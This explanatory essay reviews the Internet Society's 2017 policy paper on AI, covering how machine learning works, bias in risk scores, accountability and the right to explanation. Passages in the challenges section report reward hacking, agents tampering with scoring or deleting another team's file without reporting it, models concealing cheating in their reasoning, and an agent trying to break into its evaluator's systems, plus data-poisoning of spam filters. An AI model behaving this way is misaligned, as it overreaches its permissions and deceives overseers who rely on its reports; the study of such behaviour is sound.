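# The Internet Society's 2017 policy paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning

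## Who wrote the paper and how it explains machine learning

The Internet Society published the policy paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* on 18 April 2017. It introduces artificial intelligence (AI) to policymakers and others with a stake in the Internet. The paper explains how machine learning works, describes the problems its authors expected from the technology, and ends with seven principles and seventeen recommendations.

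### The organisation and its reasons

The Internet Society is a non-profit membership organisation that works for an open Internet. Vint Cerf, Bob Kahn and other Internet pioneers formed it in 1992, and within months its board agreed to take in the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers write the Internet's technical standards. A subsidiary has run the registry for .ORG addresses since 2003, which made the society's finances more secure. By 2017, the society was used to teaching officials about technology. According to its *Our History*, it started a programme for policymakers in 2012 because they knew too little about how the Internet worked.

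AI was a less obvious subject for the Internet Society, which took it up because it saw AI as an "Internet enabled technology". In its view, the Internet supplies much of the data from which machines learn, gives access to the remote computers that process it, and is the main place where people encounter the results. The Society reasoned that people would trust the Internet less if AI treated them badly.

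Trust was already the organisation's chief worry that spring. A month earlier, the Internet Society's *A policy framework for an open and trusted Internet* (2017) had warned of "diminishing trust" and cited a US survey in which 45% of users had changed their online behaviour out of fear. Profiling and discrimination were among the fears it listed. The organisation was also a partner in a survey about security and trust, which covered 24,225 Internet users in 24 countries. Digital Watch's *Global survey of internet user perceptions* (2017) records that the survey's presenters discussed it on 25 April.

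Trust is a slightly odd measure for AI, since people can be wrong about whether a system harms them. The Internet Society partly answered this objection in its March framework, where it wrote that building trust requires policies that address users' well-founded concerns, not just reassurance.

### How the paper came about

Carl Gahnberg and Ryan Polk of the Internet Society did the primary research and prepared the text. Steve Olshansky helped set its strategic direction. Walter Pienciak of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body for engineers, reviewed an early version, and the paper's recommendations rely on the IEEE's ethics work. Nine Internet Society staff members also commented or gave support, including Sally Wentworth, who has led the organisation since 2024. So did members of its wider community, whom the acknowledgments do not name.

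Gahnberg came to AI from the study of governance. A profile on the site of GigaNet, an academic network for research on Internet governance, lists degrees in economics, political science and international relations, and a post as policy adviser in Geneva since 2015 alongside a doctorate. This background may explain why the paper is clear about institutions and liability but takes its definition of AI from Wikipedia.

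The launch post, *Will Artificial Intelligence Change The World For the Better?* (Gahnberg, 2017), followed on 26 April. Gahnberg wrote that the aim was to support an informed debate by "de-mystifying" some basic concepts, and pointed to a recent meeting in Düsseldorf where the G20 countries' digital ministers had discussed AI with other groups. Gahnberg also acknowledged that expectations about AI's impact rested largely on predictions and estimates, a caution that is easier to miss in the paper itself.

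The policy paper opens with a foreword, a summary and an introduction, then explains machine learning. It goes on to list six "key considerations" and six "challenges", which overlap a good deal (bias, security and accountability appear in both lists). It ends with principles and recommendations, which the authors derive from what the organisation calls the user's "abilities". The Internet Society's *Championing a healthy foundation for the global Internet* lists these as the abilities to connect, speak, innovate, share, choose and trust. The Internet Society (2011) had earlier linked them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The authors describe the principles as "a first attempt to guide the debate going forward".

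### From training data to a decision

The paper borrows a definition of AI as an artificial, human-like intelligence that can "learn, reason, plan, perceive, or process natural language". It distinguishes narrow AI, which performs specific tasks within a domain, such as translation, from general AI, which could learn and perform tasks in any domain. All AI in use in 2017 was narrow. General AI was hypothetical, and the paper excludes it from its scope.

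The paper focuses on machine learning. An algorithm is a sequence of instructions for solving a problem, and ordinarily a programmer writes it. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies a learning algorithm, which infers a new set of rules from examples called training data. Those rules are the model, which then makes the decisions. This is why the paper uses the heading "Algorithms that generate Algorithms".

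Email filtering, the first everyday use on the paper's list, shows how a learning algorithm turns data into a model. As an illustration, suppose a user has sorted 100 messages, marking 40 as spam and leaving 60 as ordinary mail. A simple algorithm counts how many messages in each group contain each word, and the resulting table of counts is the model. "Prize" appears in 20 of the 40 spam messages (50%) and 3 of the 60 ordinary ones (5%), while "meeting" appears in 2 of the spam messages (5%) and 30 of the ordinary ones (50%).

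Now a new message arrives that contains "prize". Of the 23 training messages with that word, 20 were spam, so the model puts the chance of spam at 20/23, or about 87%. The user's filter junks anything above 50%, and the message goes. Another message contains both words. The filter starts from the overall odds of spam, 40 to 60, multiplies by ten because "prize" is ten times as common in spam, and divides by ten because "meeting" is ten times as common in ordinary mail:

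(40/60) × (0.50/0.05) × (0.05/0.50) = 40/60

The odds end where they began, at a 40% chance of spam, and the message reaches the inbox. (The multiplication assumes that the two words occur independently of each other within each pile, which is rarely quite true and often good enough.)

Nobody wrote a rule about prizes, and the same learning algorithm would have produced a different model from other training data. At a lottery company, for example, "prize" might appear in 30 of the 60 ordinary messages, which makes it equally common in both piles. The message that went to junk would then have an estimated 40% chance of being junk, and it would get through. In the paper's bigger examples, one type of learning algorithm could produce a model that translates languages or one that predicts the stock market, depending on the data.

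The spam filter is an example of supervised learning, in which the training data are labelled with the right answers. The paper's own example is a set of dog pictures labelled "dog". In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels and the algorithm looks for patterns, such as which items an online shop's customers often buy together. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards and punishments it receives from its environment, and the paper gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for staying on the road. The paper adds that one model may use a mix of techniques.

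The authors trace neural networks, a kind of model patterned on the brain, to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and they give three reasons why the boom in machine learning came some seventy years later. The first is data. Just over 3 billion people and an estimated 17 billion devices and sensors were online, and storage had become cheap. The second is computing power. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a human champion at the board game Go, used about 280 graphics cards and 1,920 standard processors. The third is new techniques, above all "deep learning", which arranges neural networks in many layers.

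### How well the explanation holds up

The best part of the explanation is its distinction between the learning algorithm and the model. It prepares the reader to see that a company can publish its full learning algorithm without revealing how a decision was reached, because the decision comes from the model. This hardly matters for the spam filter, since anyone can read a table of word counts. But a deep network stores its rules as a great many numerical weights, and a single weight may not correspond to anything as easy to understand as the word "prize". The authors note that even the programmer may be unable to follow the model's logic, and several of the challenges they go on to name result from this.

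The authors are less careful about data when they write, "The more data available to train the algorithm, the more it learns." In the spam filter example, adding a second copy of the same 100 messages would double every count but leave every ratio unchanged, and adding a thousand mislabelled messages would make the filter worse. Extra data help when they carry new and accurate information about the task. The authors partly correct themselves when they discuss bias, repeating the old saying "garbage in, garbage out".

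The Internet Society then makes the bolder claim that many recent advances owed less to radical innovation in learning algorithms than to the enormous amount of data that the Internet had made available. It gives no source for this claim, which also fits poorly with its own explanation of the boom a few paragraphs later, where it gives computing power and new techniques as much weight as data.

Later measurements on language models do not support that ranking. Two months after the policy paper came out, researchers introduced the transformer, a neural-network design that became the standard one for language. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which draws on 103 transformer models and 127 others, estimates that without this design, a developer would have needed about seven times the computation to do as well. All algorithmic improvements over nine years together cut the computation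 needed by a factor of about 20,000. Because successive factors multiply, it is fair to compare them by their logarithms, and the transformer's share is log 7 / log 20,000, or about a fifth. Growth in computing power probably contributed more than all the algorithmic improvements together.

The gain may be larger than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with the LSTM, an older design. It puts the difference at about 77-fold for the computing budgets of 2017 and finds that it widened as training runs grew. So the new algorithm mattered a great deal, and more so because people had the computing power to exploit it. The 2017 paper, however, described advances up to that spring, and these studies largely concern what came afterwards. The quantity of data still matters too, since bigger training runs usually mean bigger models and more text.

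Developers still credit better algorithms for advances in AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms account for a large part of the recent rise in AI ability, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times). McCandlish also wrote that more efficient training produces better models with the same computing power or less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that each year developers need around six times less computation to train a model of the same ability.

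The cause of such a figure is harder to identify. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of this "algorithmic" progress might be progress in data quality. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered, heavily processed and often machine-written text that targets the tasks they care about. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed 3% of the computation. The evidence is still imprecise (published estimates of the yearly gain run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold), and the Epoch author doubts that better data can explain all of the progress. Even if data quality is the main driver, the 2017 sentence is only half right. It credits the volume of data that billions of people and devices generate, whereas the gains Epoch describes come from selecting and manufacturing data,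 which is deliberate and expensive work.

### The systems that the scope left out

Setting general AI aside was a reasonable choice in April 2017. The systems the paper lists as current uses filter mail, recommend films, flag odd bank transactions or recognise speech, and they gave policymakers enough to deal with. But the most prominent systems of 2026 fit neither of the paper's categories. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety, calls them general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. They are too broad to be narrow AI. They also differ from the paper's general AI, a hypothetical machine that can learn and do anything. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every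 week, and the report found that the systems answered expert-level science questions well but still had trouble counting the objects in an image.

Much of the paper's 2017 vocabulary still applies to how developers build these models. According to the previous edition of the same review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers first gather and prepare data on a large scale. Pre-training on those data produces a "base model" with general background knowledge, which is then fine-tuned with curated feedback and specialised data sets. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The goal here is a good answer, whereas in the paper's example it was a car that stays on the road. Pre-training falls somewhere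 between the paper's supervised and unsupervised learning, because a language model practises predicting the next piece of a text, and the right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

The paper assumed that each model would have its own task, with a translator trained on one body of data and a stock-market predictor on another. That assumption has failed. A single base model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and other companies adapt it to their own uses. Officials can't learn much about the risks of such a model by asking what it is for.

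A model's abilities depend less on its training data than the 2017 paper implies. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work that developers do after the initial training. Without any new training, developers can let a model use more computing power on each question, so that it generates intermediate steps before it answers. This markedly improves its results in mathematics, science and software engineering.

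## The challenges the paper names

Opacity is the first challenge the policy paper lists, and it makes several of the others harder to address. An engineer can't correct a bias without finding it, and a court will struggle to assign blame for a decision nobody can explain.

### Models that nobody can follow

The Internet Society gives insurance payouts and the actions of self-driving cars as examples of decisions that people need to understand. After a crash, for instance, the manufacturer has to know why the car swerved in order to fix it, and a court has to know in order to decide who is liable.

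The paper's source on opacity is Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), which describes three causes. A company or government may keep an algorithm secret, perhaps to guard it from competitors or from people who would game it. The code may be public, but most people can't read code. A model may also combine so many inputs and weights that even the programmers who trained it can't follow its logic.

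These causes need different remedies. A court can order a company to hand over its files, and an expert can read them on the public's behalf. But if the files contain a deep network, the expert won't find a statement of why the car swerved. Even a model that experts can read may not provide the kind of reason a person would give. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter. An expert can list the words that count most heavily in it, but a person wouldn't give that list as the reason for calling a message a scam.

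Burrell's article supports the claims the policy paper cites it for. But the policy paper covers secrecy and literacy in a single sentence, and secrecy is often the more immediate obstacle. For example, Virginia's sentencing commission refused to give a newspaper detailed data that could have revealed how risk scores affected racial disparities, according to The Marshall Project's *The New Science of Sentencing* (2015).

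### Biased data and criminal risk scores

The policy paper cites the same article for its main example of bias. Some US courts use algorithms to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The paper warns that a model trained on racially biased data may assign higher risk to people of one race.

The article supports this only in part, because most of the 60 or more tools it describes are questionnaires that award points. The Marshall Project applied a draft of Pennsylvania's tool to Milton Fosque, a Philadelphia man who had gone to jail after a third arrest for drunk driving. Fosque would get four points for past arrests, one for being male and one for living in an urban county. His total would be 6 out of 13, and 49% of people with such a profile reoffend. This scoring doesn't require machine learning, and anyone can see where the points came from. The article's one example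 of machine learning is a tool that the statistician Richard Berk built for Philadelphia's probation department.

Still, the article explains well how bias gets into risk scores. Where police patrol a neighbourhood heavily, they arrest more of its residents, whether or not they commit more crimes, and each arrest can raise a later score. Black defendants also receive points for urban addresses more often. A learning algorithm would pick up the same patterns from the same records. Pennsylvania's courts began using a risk tool at sentencing in July 2020, after long and contentious development (The Regulatory Review, *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*, 2020).

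It would be natural to conclude that accurate data would make the scores fair. But Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it need not, using an identity that holds for any method of sorting people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of people scored as high-risk who reoffend. FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders wrongly scored as low-risk, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly scored as high-risk.

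Suppose a score works equally well, by two of these measures, in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend (PPV = 0.6), and the score misses 30% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.3). The groups differ only in their base rates.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high score | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone with a high score | 583 | 233 |
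| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 233 | 93 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high score in the first group as in the second. This gap can arise even if the records are accurate and the programmer is not prejudiced. The identity follows from the definitions of the rates, so it also applies to a judge who sorts defendants by instinct.

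A dispute of this kind had already broken out over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high scorers in both groups had much the same chance of reoffending. Both claims were correct. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants and found that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white ones reoffended. When these rates differ, no score can match the groups on both error rates and on the chance that a high scorer reoffends, unless it predicts perfectly.

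Somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up. Lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level, while keeping PPV equal, would mean failing to flag about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ a little, for example by using a different cut-off for each group, though a cut-off based on race would be open to legal challenge.

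Bad data can also make a test of fairness unreliable. The records include only the reoffenders who were caught, and in the figures Chouldechova cites, US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch reoffenders from one group more often than from another, the measured base rates are wrong too.

The policy paper also names a privacy risk: demand for training data encourages companies to collect more of it, and machine learning can help to identify people in anonymized data. It gives no source or example, but Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had already published a good one. Their *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008) examined film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Anyone who knew that much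 about a subscriber's viewing could then look up the subscriber's other ratings.

### Systems that misbehave

The policy paper's discussion of accidents relies on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). One of the problems it covers is reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated goal in a way its designer did not intend. For example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot wants a clean office but has to reward something measurable, such as how few messes the robot's camera detects. The robot can then earn the reward by covering messes or switching off the camera instead of cleaning. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. The policy paper's example is a robot that sweeps dirt under a carpet.

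The robot is fictional, but Amodei and colleagues also mention a real case. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, and the algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby PC.

The policy paper also mentions indifference to side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but can't list everything in an office that the robot should leave alone.

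Another danger comes from exploration. In reinforcement learning, a system has to try something new now and then, in case it works better than what has worked so far. The policy paper gives its own example, a self-driving car that tries out the wrong side of the road. Amodei and colleagues wrote about helicopters that fly into the ground and a robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They also described precautions, such as doing much of the exploring in a simulator or programming a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too low. Fixed rules like that one work less well where designers can't foresee the dangers, as in running a power grid. The car is a rather weak example, because its developer has every reason to do the risky learning in simulation.

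The policy paper omits a problem from the same source that was probably more pressing for the systems of 2017. A model can fail on data unlike its training data and still report high confidence. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, for instance, did very badly on noisy ones and often gave wrong answers with high confidence. A medical model with this fault could report such high confidence in a wrong diagnosis that no doctor would think to check it.

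Reward hacking has become much easier to observe since then, because companies now use AI agents for long tasks with little supervision. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and the company runs each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent was assigned to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

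OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios itself, so these rates don't measure how often the agents cheat in everyday use. The differences between models are more informative. The rates for Google's two models differ nearly eightfold, which suggests that reward hacking depends a good deal on how developers train a model.

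The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, finding that more capable models did not attempt to cheat more often. AISI used an automated monitor to examine models' behaviour in hacking exercises with set rules, and every model attempted to cheat some of the time.

The same tests also showed a limit to written reasoning as a remedy for the opacity that Burrell described. Many models now write out their reasoning in words, but in AISI's tests this reasoning often did not mention the cheating. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

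### People who manipulate the system

The policy paper uses "adversarial learning" to mean the deliberate manipulation of a learning system. Its best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, and the policy paper repeats this account and adds that the users trained Tay to behave that way. "Trained" may be too strong, because users could also make Tay post something by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft's public apology did not explain which weakness the attackers had exploited.

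Spam filters are a clearer case. In the word-counting filter from the earlier example, "meeting" appeared in 2 spam messages and 30 ordinary ones, so a new message with that word has a 2/32 chance of being spam, or about 6%. If an attacker then sends 30 junk messages containing "meeting" and the user marks them as spam, the counts become 32 and 30, the estimate rises to 52%, and genuine invitations start going to the junk folder. A user who loses enough mail this way may turn the filter off, which lets all of the attacker's spam through. The policy paper's source, *Adversarial machine learning* (Huang and colleagues, 2011), describes such attacks on spam filters and on systems that detect abnormal network traffic, so it supports the claim well.

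### Who is at fault

With ordinary software, an investigator can often trace a bad decision to a particular instruction and to whoever wrote it. With machine learning, nobody wrote the rule behind the decision, and the learning algorithm may have worked as it should. Another company may have supplied the training data, and users may have changed the model's behaviour since. The Internet Society asks whether the programmers of Microsoft's chatbot Tay or the Twitter users who manipulated it would have been responsible if it had made criminal threats.

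The paper attributes the difficulty of assigning responsibility to the fact that no one can explain what a model did. This doesn't fit the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, where everyone knew roughly what had happened and the hard part was dividing the blame. It does fit a crash involving a self-driving car with an opaque model, because no one can show what went wrong or whether more care would have prevented it. Better interpretability would help after such a crash, but it would do little to settle who was to blame for Tay.

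AI agents have since attempted harmful acts that nobody intended. AISI once gave a model a hacking exercise that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It did no damage, but if it had, the model's developer could have blamed the faulty exercise, and AISI could have blamed the model's training.

The policy paper also asserts that programmers in most countries are not liable for damage caused by flaws in their algorithms, and that they would probably stop innovating if they were liable. It cites no source for either claim, and neither is obvious. Programmers usually work for companies, and a company can be liable even when the programmer is not.

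### The 47% of jobs

The policy paper predicts that AI will make products cheaper and create some jobs, but also automate others within ten or twenty years. It cites some forecasts that up to 47% of US jobs could be automated.

The 47% figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used these labels to train a model that estimated the probability for 702 occupations. The figure is the share of US employment in occupations that the model put above 70%. It refers to work that computers might be able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost, so the policy paper makes their estimate sound more like a forecast than it was.

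Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn challenged the method in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). People with the same job title do different tasks, and a bookkeeper who spends half the week advising clients is harder to replace than one who only enters figures. Using survey data on individual workers' tasks and the same 70% threshold, they estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk.

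The policy paper should have mentioned the lower estimate too. Amodei and colleagues list both studies among their references, and the White House report on AI and the economy, which the policy paper cites, gives a range of 9% to 47% for the share of jobs threatened by automation. A policymaker who sees only the 47% figure might prepare for far greater job losses than one who sees the full range.

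Studies from 2025 found small effects overall, though perhaps not for everyone. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found more cause for concern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used US payroll records. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations had fared better. But both studies cover the years before the agents of 2026, so they can't show how many jobs those agents will replace.

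The policy paper's other economic concern is the gap between countries. Companies have moved production to emerging economies because labour is cheaper there, but they have less reason to do so if they can automate the work at home. The paper also warns that inequality could grow if a few companies or places come to dominate AI. It presents both effects as possibilities and gives no evidence for either.

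### Governing the effects

The last challenge is governance. The Internet Society says that the institutions for governing AI were still at an early stage, and mentions a UN expert group on autonomous weapons and the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies had set up. It adds that people will have to govern the technology's impact as well as the technology itself.

An inspector who looked only at risk-scoring tools would miss how officials use the scores. In Philadelphia, the probation department ran a randomised trial in which some low-risk offenders had to report less than half as often as before. The Marshall Project reports that this led to no meaningful rise in arrests and let officers oversee far more people. Under Pennsylvania's sentencing plan, by contrast, a high score could mean more time in prison.

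Job losses are an even clearer case, because a model that does a bookkeeper's work accurately and cheaply has no fault for a regulator to correct. Any help for the bookkeeper has to come from other measures, such as retraining or unemployment benefits.

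## The seven principles and what they would require

The Internet Society responds to these challenges with seven principles and seventeen recommendations. Each principle states an aim and comes with recommended steps towards it. Responsible deployment has six recommendations, while the economic principle and open governance have one each.

| Principle | Recommendation | Who has to act | Can an outsider check it? |
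|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics in design and deployment | Follow ethical standards | Researchers, industry | Only against a finished standard |
| | Make ethics a condition of funding | Governments | Yes, given such a standard |
| Interpretability | Be able to account for a system's behaviour; in some safety-critical systems, supply information after accidents | Designers | The second half |
| | Give users basic explanations on request | Service providers | Yes, though not easily whether they are true |
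| Public empowerment | Make "algorithmic literacy" a basic skill | Nobody named | No |
| | Tell the public enough to question outcomes | Nobody named | No, since "enough" has no measure |
| Responsible deployment | Include an off-switch, and perhaps human checks on new strategies | Designers | Yes |
| | Test before deployment and monitor afterwards | Whoever deploys the system | Yes, but with no set amount |
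| | Collect little data, delete it, encrypt it and restrict access | Operators | Yes |
| | Avoid biased, inaccurate, incomplete or misleading data | Developers | Not fully |
| | Secure systems that connect to the Internet | Developers, operators | Partly |
| | Protect good-faith security researchers, who should report flaws responsibly | Governments, researchers | Yes |
| Accountability | Clarify how existing law applies | Governments | Partly |
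| | Let users challenge harmful decisions | Policymakers | Yes |
| | Assign liability in advance | Governments, with others | Yes |
| Social and economic impacts | Hold a continuing dialogue | Everyone | Only that people met |
| Open governance | Govern in an open and inclusive way | Governing bodies | Partly |

An inspector can look for an off-switch or a deletion schedule, and a lawyer can read whether a statute protects security researchers. But even the concrete recommendations leave out the numbers. The Internet Society wants autonomous systems "extensively tested" before deployment, for instance, and for a car that could mean a great deal of driving. US roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car has a death rate of p per mile, its chance of covering n miles without a death is about e^(−pn). To show with 95% confidence that the car does better than the national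 rate, a company needs enough deathless miles to push that chance down to 5%:

n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles

A thousand cars driving 300 miles a day would take nearly three years, and the company might have to start again after a big software update. In practice, the company has to rely on simulation, data from less serious crashes, and the monitoring after deployment that the same recommendation calls for.

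The Internet Society's ethics recommendations use unfinished IEEE work as their example of ethical standards. The first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE's main document on the subject, came out in 2016, and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a second version from 2017. In April 2017, a government that wanted to make ethics a condition of its grants had no settled standard to put in the contract.

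### A self-driving car after a crash

Suppose a self-driving taxi fails to brake for a cyclist carrying a ladder at dusk, and breaks her leg. One company built the car, another supplied the model that recognises objects, a third labelled that model's training images, and a fourth runs the taxi service.

The interpretability principle would require a self-driving car to supply information about an accident. If the car hit a cyclist, its log might show that the model misclassified the cyclist as a road sign and never sent a signal to the brakes. Engineers would then know where to look, but not why the model made the mistake.

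Under responsible deployment, the companies would have to produce their test results, and an investigator would ask whether they had tested the car at dusk with cyclists carrying awkward loads. The off-switch would have done little for the cyclist, because a car going 50 kilometres an hour travels about 21 metres while a passenger takes a second and a half to notice her and press the button. The privacy recommendation works against the investigation, because under it the company should delete data it no longer needs. The Internet Society does not say how long a taxi should keep video of passers-by in case one of them is later hurt.

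The accountability principle would require the law to say in advance which of the four companies pays. It leaves the choice to governments.

The cyclist also falls outside much of the paper's protection, because the paper gives the rights to request an explanation and to challenge a decision to "users", and the cyclist, unlike the passenger, isn't a user of the taxi. The ethics principle is narrow as well, since it asks designers to avoid security risks "to the Internet and Internet users", which fits threats such as botnets better than physical injuries.

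The other principles apply before the crash. If they had been followed, the cyclist would have learned that such cars can misidentify what is around them (public empowerment), cyclists would have had a say in the rules for testing the cars (open governance), and people would have started discussing taxi drivers' jobs (the economic principle).

### Accounting for models that nobody can follow

The Internet Society sets a "minimum requirement" that the designer can account for a system's behaviour, but acknowledges that even the programmer may be unable to understand a learned model. Read strictly, the requirement would have ruled out the deep networks behind speech recognition, which the paper lists among the everyday uses of AI.

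The best reply is that a designer can account for behaviour without tracing every weight. After the taxi crash, an engineer could take the recorded images, remove the ladder and run the model again. If it recognises a cyclist, the ladder caused the error. Such methods measure how much each input influences the output without looking inside the model. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, one of the policy paper's sources, mentioned promising research on them but were much less hopeful about explaining the weights of a deep network. Testing this way can confirm a suspected cause, but it won't identify every other load that would fool the model.

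### The dispute over a right to explanation

The Internet Society wrote that users should be able to get a basic explanation of a decision. It also pointed to a "right to explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, citing Goodman and Flaxman, who wrote that the law would "effectively create" such a right.

Lawyers soon disputed this. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example when the person consents, but even then they can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The article doesn't mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals are part of the preamble, which is not itself law.

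Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguished general explanations of how a system works from specific explanations of individual decisions. A lender can tell any applicant in advance that its model considers income and past debts. It can tell her which facts counted against her, and how heavily, only after it has refused her. They argued that the GDPR required only general explanations, and that legislators appeared to have dropped specific ones on purpose, since an earlier draft had included them. They listed the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* among the works that had claimed the GDPR required specific explanations too, so two of the Internet Society's guides had made the same contestable claim.

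Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They considered this a right to explanation, whatever it is called, and argued that the information must at least enable people to use their other rights. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), however, concluded that the texts did not firmly establish the right and that countries might interpret them differently.

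The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. The court found in Article 15 "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. The policy paper's claim turned out to be largely correct, although the paper had presented a disputed reading as settled law.

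The right still covers only fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a 2023 judgment had already widened this category to include a credit score if another company "draws strongly" on it.

Handing over an algorithm does not satisfy the court, because most people couldn't understand it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this type of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refused her on an income of €1,400 a month but would have accepted her on €1,600. The lender can find this out by changing the income and running the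 model again, even if nobody understands the model's weights.

A simple explanation can still be false. According to the judgment's account of the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information showing very good credit, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The policy paper does not provide for anyone to check what a company tells its users.

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, adds another right. Its *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people ask about the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human took part in the decision. The article's start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* identifies these as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article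 86 is in a different chapter, so the right appears to apply already. But a company might argue that the right has little effect until Section 1 applies, because that section contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

These later laws resemble the policy paper's recommendations, but the resemblance doesn't show that legislators took anything from it.

### Explanations that help attackers

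The Internet Society asks for explanations but generally advises against "full transparency" about techniques and training data, because attackers could use the details to manipulate a system. These positions are largely compatible, since a customer who wants to know why a company refused her doesn't need its training data. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. An accident investigator could also examine the taxi's model in confidence.

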